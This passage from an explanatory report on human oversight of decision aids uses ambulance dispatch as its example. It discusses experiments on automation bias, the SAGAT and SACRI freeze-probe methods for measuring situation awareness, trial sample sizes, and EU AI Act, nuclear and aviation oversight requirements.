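The jump from 30% to 70% is the most doubtful assumption, since showing more reasoning hardly changed how often the students in the vehicle experiment rejected wrong advice. If dispatchers behaved like those students, they would follow about 14 of the 50 wrong recommendations with either display, but with the fuller display they would refuse about 86 good recommendations instead of 133. That reduction would still make the fuller display worthwhile, though it would do little for a patient waiting beyond Mill Road.

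The calculation also leaves out reading time. Suppose following wrong advice delays an ambulance by 5 minutes, as it would on Mill Road, and refusing good advice delays it by 30 seconds. At the rates in the table, the fuller display saves about 90 minutes over 1,000 calls, or just over 5 seconds per call. If dispatchers needed 10 seconds to read it, the average patient would wait longer. The service might still accept the longer average wait, since 5 minutes can matter far more to one patient than a few seconds do to many, but making the display quicker to read would be better.

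Designers can show some states only when they matter. The aid can detect when a district is about to lose its last ambulance, so it could display the district's cover only on those calls. But it can't detect when a road closure matters, so it has to show the route on every call.

The service would have to measure its own rates before relying on any of these totals. Jamieson and Skraaning report that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models did little to predict how well operators would perform. They prefer to build prototypes and test them in conditions close to the real work.

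## Testing whether operators still know what they need

A prototype can be made on paper. Before anyone programmed a display for redirecting missiles, Cummings and Guerlain tested a printed version on 64 students to find out whether a computer's recommendation would help or mislead people.

### A test on paper

The students came from a University of Virginia course on human-machine interfaces. Each had about an hour and a half of training, including six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on reading the display. Six of the original 70 did too badly to continue.

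The display was a table with a row for each missile and a column for each target. If a missile could switch to the new target, its cell showed how much time was left to decide. One version also had shaded circles that ranked the three candidate missiles. Students listened to a briefing, looked at a map projected at the front of the classroom, and circled their answer while a classmate timed them with a stopwatch. Every student did one trial with the circles and one without, and Cummings and Guerlain varied which came first.

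For half of the students, the trial with the circles included intelligence that the algorithm could not use, which made its recommendation wrong.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time with and without the aid | Faster with the aid, F(1,62) = 37.1 | < .001 |
| Accuracy with and without the aid | No significant difference | .222 |
| Accuracy when the aid was right and when it was wrong | More wrong answers when the aid was wrong | .024 |

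A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

Students decided just as quickly when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. Few of them may have stopped to work out why the intelligence conflicted with the circles, although a small delay could easily have gone undetected.

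Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to bias people, and that designers should change it or leave it out. In their next prototype, which ran on a computer, they set the search for candidate missiles at level 7 and the choice of missile at level 1, with no recommendation. They thought a cautious design suited a new weapon whose controllers had not yet developed their own ways of deciding.

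### What the paper test could not show

The experiment recorded what students chose and how long they took, but not what they knew. A student who circled the wrong missile may have forgotten the intelligence, or remembered it and trusted the algorithm anyway. A single question after each trial could have shown which had happened.

The trials with wrong advice may also have been harder because students had to combine the table with an extra piece of information. Showing that the circles caused the mistakes would require having students solve the same problem with the same extra information but no circles. Cummings and Guerlain do not report that comparison.

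The paper describes the aid as level 2, which its scale defines as offering a complete set of options. But the circles ranked the options, and a solid black circle marked the best fit, which is close to recommending one missile (level 4). The version it calls level 1 also gave some help, since it had already identified which missiles could reach the target. So the experiment compared a shortlist with a ranked shortlist, and doesn't show how people would do without computer help.

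The statistical analysis also has a problem. Cummings and Guerlain analysed accuracy with the McNemar test, which is for paired answers, such as the same student's answers with and without the aid. But each student used the aid only once, so right and wrong recommendations seem to have gone to separate halves of the class, whose answers can't be paired. A test for independent groups, such as Fisher's exact test, would have suited that comparison. The value of .024, which is the main statistical evidence that the aid misled anyone, is therefore hard to interpret.

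Dropping the recommendation was still reasonable. Its only demonstrated benefit was speed, and the designers could add it later.

### A fuller trial

An ambulance service could run a stronger test in a training room, with recorded calls and a simulated map. It should compare three versions of the screen: one with no aid, one with only the recommendation, and one that adds the route, the other ambulances' times and the loss of cover. Without the first version, the service could find that dispatchers do better with the fuller screen than with the recommendation alone, but miss that they do better still with no aid.

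Most calls should be ordinary, with a few that test particular knowledge states.

| Type of call | What the researchers arrange | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The recommendation is right | Which ambulances are free? |
| Wrong advice | The recommended ambulance is the last one in its district, and another is almost as close | Which districts would have no free ambulance? |
| A fact only the dispatcher has | A radio message reports that a road on the recommended route is closed | How soon will the recommended ambulance arrive? |
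| Sudden takeover | The position feed freezes | Where is each ambulance now? |

During the takeover, the researchers should also record how long dispatchers take to notice the frozen feed and how long they then take to make a sound choice. If someone announces that the feed has failed, the trial will measure only the second of these times.

Wrong advice has to be rare in the test. If the aid is wrong on every other call, dispatchers will soon check everything, which they wouldn't do at work. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment suggests that this could make the fuller screen look better than it would be in service. It is better to give each dispatcher a long run of good recommendations with only one or two bad ones. Results for the first bad one should be reported separately, because dispatchers who have just caught an error will be watching for the next.

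The researchers can then compare what each dispatcher knew with what they chose.

| | Good choice | Bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the relevant fact | The dispatcher could probably do it again | The dispatcher misjudged the fact or trusted the aid over it, so more information may not help |
| Did not know it | Luck, or the aid happened to be right | The screen may have hidden a knowledge state, or the dispatcher may have overlooked it |

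A trial that records only choices would count a dispatcher who confirmed a good recommendation without knowing anything about it as a success.

### Pausing to ask

To find out what people know in the middle of a task, researchers can stop the simulation, blank the screens and ask them. Mica Endsley developed the best-known version of this freeze-probe method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and used it mainly with fighter pilots. She explains how to run it in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), the proceedings of a conference in Florida:

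- Pause at random times. If pauses always follow certain events, people learn to predict them and prepare.
- Wait three to five minutes before the first pause, so that people have time to build up a picture of the situation.
- Draw the questions at random from a set covering everything the operator needs to know. If researchers always ask about road closures, dispatchers will watch for road closures and may neglect something else.
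- Encourage people to guess, since they also rely on assumptions when they make decisions, and count unanswered questions as wrong.
- Restart after a fixed time, even if people have not finished.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, reviewed 14 earlier reviews and recommend SAGAT as the best current method. They advise pausing each scenario at least two or three times, for no more than two minutes each time, and asking about 10 to 15 questions per pause. They also advise against adding together scores for different kinds of question. Separate scores are particularly important when looking for bypassed states, because a dispatcher could answer 90% of the questions correctly and never know which district had lost its cover.

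The questions should separate data from the knowledge states people infer from them. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives an example from a simulated task in which people manage pumps and fuel tanks. Some questions concern whether a particular pump is on. Others concern whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which people can answer reliably only if they know the state of every pump connected to the tank and how the pumps' effects combine. After each trial, participants answered 18 yes/no questions from a bank of 91. Someone who knew nothing would get about nine right by guessing, so a score of 11 or 12 would be only slightly better than chance.

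Some questions have several correct answers. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a display for supervising drones, researchers compared each answer with the state that the simulation had recorded at the moment of the pause. If *G* is the set of correct items and *R* is the set the person named, the score is

|*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G* ∪ *R*|

or the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose ambulances 4, 7 and 12 are free, and a dispatcher names 4, 7 and 9. Two are in both sets and four are in either, so the score is 0.5. The dispatcher loses marks both for forgetting ambulance 12 and for thinking that ambulance 9 was free. For predictions, the researchers scored whether the answer fit the reason the person gave for it. A person could therefore earn full marks for a well-argued prediction that turned out to be wrong.

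SACRI, a method for nuclear control rooms, addresses a different scoring problem, which is that an operator who always answers "no change" in a steady plant will usually be right. Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø explain in Garland and Endsley's volume that SACRI counts both the changes an operator correctly reports and the reported changes that have not happened, then combines the two counts into one measure. It has three questions about each of 35 plant measurements, covering its past, present and future, and asks 12 of the 105 questions at each pause.

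An early experiment by Collier and Follesø shows why it is worth asking people what is on their screens instead of assuming they know. They sometimes froze a list of alarms while a separate graphical overview kept working. The three most qualified participants scored 0.81 while the list was frozen and only 0.62 after it started updating again, where guessing would score about 0.5. Collier and Follesø suspected that the live list and the overview together gave people too much to take in. But the group was small, and its scores did not change when a live list froze.

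### Objections to pausing

Pauses might disturb the work they are meant to measure. Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions between them. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no pause. In the others, they knew there might be one, and half of those had one. Neither the pauses nor the expectation of them significantly changed how many enemy aircraft the pilots shot down (p = .861) or how often they were shot down themselves (p = .223).

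That is reassuring but not conclusive. The analysis treated the 90 missions as independent, although they came from only six people, and it could have missed a modest effect. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of 11 studies found that SAGAT worsened performance or workload.

A more serious objection is that the questions can act as reminders. A dispatcher who has to say when ambulance 7 will arrive may think of Mill Road and send ambulance 4 instead. Such reminders might even improve performance, so Endsley's test would not rule them out. Moens and colleagues accept that researchers still don't know whether the questions change what people are aware of. The ambulance service could reduce the problem by placing some pauses just after the dispatcher chooses, and by running half of the sessions without pauses, as Endsley suggests for cautious researchers.

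Blank screens also turn the questions into a test of memory, and an operator who can find the route in two seconds may not need to remember it. The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on, asks one question at a time during the task and records how long the person takes to answer. Moens and colleagues report that it detected expected differences less often than SAGAT did, and harmed performance or increased workload in six of 15 studies. It may be worth using both methods for bypassed states, since answers given with the screens blank show what dispatchers have in mind, and answers given with the screens on show whether they can work out the rest before the ambulance leaves.

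The evidence for SAGAT is also less independent than its size suggests. Moens and colleagues note that all the evidence they found for its validity comes from one author's reviews, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. In 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the difference researchers expected 94% of the time, but treating this as a success rate assumes that their expectations were correct.

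Pausing is also rarely possible in real work. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) notes that it is hard to arrange even in exercises, especially with several people in different places. Asking people afterwards to rate their own awareness is much easier, but Moens and colleagues found that such ratings mostly reflect confidence and workload. FirstEnergy's operators would probably have rated their awareness highly at 15:00, although their alarm software had stopped working three-quarters of an hour earlier.

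### How many trials are enough

Even if dispatchers with the fuller screen catch wrong advice all 30 times they face it, we can't comfortably rule out a true miss rate of nearly 10%. If they missed one wrong recommendation in ten, they would still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row.

In general, after *n* trials without a miss, the highest rate *p* that remains plausible at the usual 95% level comes from solving

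(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 20 trials, *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a miss | True miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If three dispatchers do ten trials each, one careful person could account for a third of the results, so adding people is better than adding trials per person.

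Comparing two screens usually takes more data. In the previous section's hypothetical example, dispatchers caught 30% of wrong recommendations with the bare screen and 70% with the fuller one. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference of that size, a trial would need about 24 wrong recommendations per screen. If the fuller screen raised the rate only to 40%, the trial would need about 360. If each dispatcher sees only one wrong recommendation, few ambulance services have enough dispatchers for the larger trial. A small trial can therefore reveal a serious problem with a screen but can't show that two screens are equally good.

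Researchers also need many pauses. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each question, for each version of the display, have been adequate. If researchers draw 12 questions at random from a bank of 60, each question comes up at one pause in five on average, so collecting 30 answers would take about 150 pauses per version. Endsley allows them to ask a few important questions at every pause, provided they mix these with random ones. If they asked the question about lost cover every time, they would need only 30 pauses per version, or ten sessions with three pauses each.

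The service should decide before the trial what result would make it change the screen. Otherwise, it will be tempted to dismiss two missed road closures as bad luck.

### What rules and guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

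The requirement does not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes AI systems that dispatch emergency services, but a program that only compares driving times may not count as AI under the Act.

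Article 14 comes close to requiring that operators have the knowledge states they need, but doesn't say how to check this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been trained. Or researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time, and record whether they notice its errors and correctly override them. Checklists need few resources, but a system can pass without anyone being able to oversee it. Experiments give real evidence of whether people can oversee the system, but they need specialists, and the results may not hold for another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using an experiment when a checklist does not give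 a clear answer.

The screen that displays only "Send ambulance 7" and a confirm button could do well on a careless checklist, because the dispatcher can refuse the advice and a training course can cover automation bias. But even a dispatcher who understands automation bias can't see from it that the route uses Mill Road. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a related criticism that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the duty to enable awareness of the bias to be hard to enforce.

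Nuclear guidance puts more weight on testing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews companies' human factors work using O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues' *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012). An earlier edition, the NRC's *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2*, lists twelve elements for review, including how designers divide functions between people and machines, how they validate the design, and how the plant monitors human performance afterwards. According to the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD-NEA, 2021), validation under this guidance means performance-based tests of the integrated system, not of each display separately. Such a test could reveal the problem in Collier and Follesø's experiment, where two displays may have been harder to follow together.

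A validation test should measure the crew's awareness as well as their performance, because a crew can perform well without knowing what is happening.

Rule 25.1302 in both the US and European certification standards for large aircraft requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where that matters to the crew's tasks, and to let the crew intervene. An autopilot whose response depends on a reference altitude that it doesn't display, like the one Heymann and Degani analysed, would be hard to defend under this rule. NASA's human-system standard, one of the sources for Mavridou and colleagues' taxonomy, requires systems to show the status of automation and notify people when its mode changes. These requirements cover machine states well, but they don't ensure that anyone knows what following a recommendation would sacrifice.

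Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that maintaining or improving situation awareness is a common requirement for systems in operational testing, but that there is no single standard method for measuring it. A buyer who wants proof should therefore specify in the contract the questions operators must be able to answer. For example, a supplier can test the requirement that "the dispatcher can state which district would lose cover", but not that "the system supports situation awareness".

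### Signs that a knowledge state has gone missing

The software, the staff and the roads keep changing after a trial ends. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a "human in the loop" is no evidence of oversight unless somebody examines what that person does. Their proposals include studying how often people override an AI system and how often they go along with it.

A low override rate may mean only that the aid is good. The service can learn more by checking a sample of past recommendations against what happened. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and dispatchers refused only 20 in total, they followed at least 30 wrong ones. Recordings of those calls may show whether the dispatcher had any way of knowing that the recommendation was wrong.

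Measuring how long dispatchers take to confirm recommendations can help too. If they confirm faster than anyone could read the route, they aren't reading it. It is also worrying if they take no longer when a radio message conflicts with the advice, like the students who decided just as quickly when the recommendation was wrong.

Workarounds, like the Comair pilots' habit of resting a leg against the trim wheel, are often the clearest sign that a system doesn't show operators what they need to know. A dispatcher might keep a paper list of closed roads beside the screen, or radio a crew to ask which way they are going. A manager who bans the list because it looks untidy may remove the dispatcher's only way to check the system's recommendation against road closures.

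A few minutes after an ordinary call, supervisors can also ask the dispatcher why that ambulance went. "It was the closest, and Harbour still had another one" is a good answer. If dispatchers usually answer "The system picked it", they may no longer know the reasons, or they may just not bother to give them. Supervisors can usually tell which by asking what would have made the dispatchers choose a different ambulance.

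Sometimes other people learn about a problem before the operator does, as AEP did in 2003. Ambulance crews might keep reporting that dispatchers have sent them down closed roads, or a neighbouring service might keep asking why Harbour has no cover. The dispatchers' service should treat each of these calls as a sign of a possible fault in its display, even if no patient has been harmed so far.
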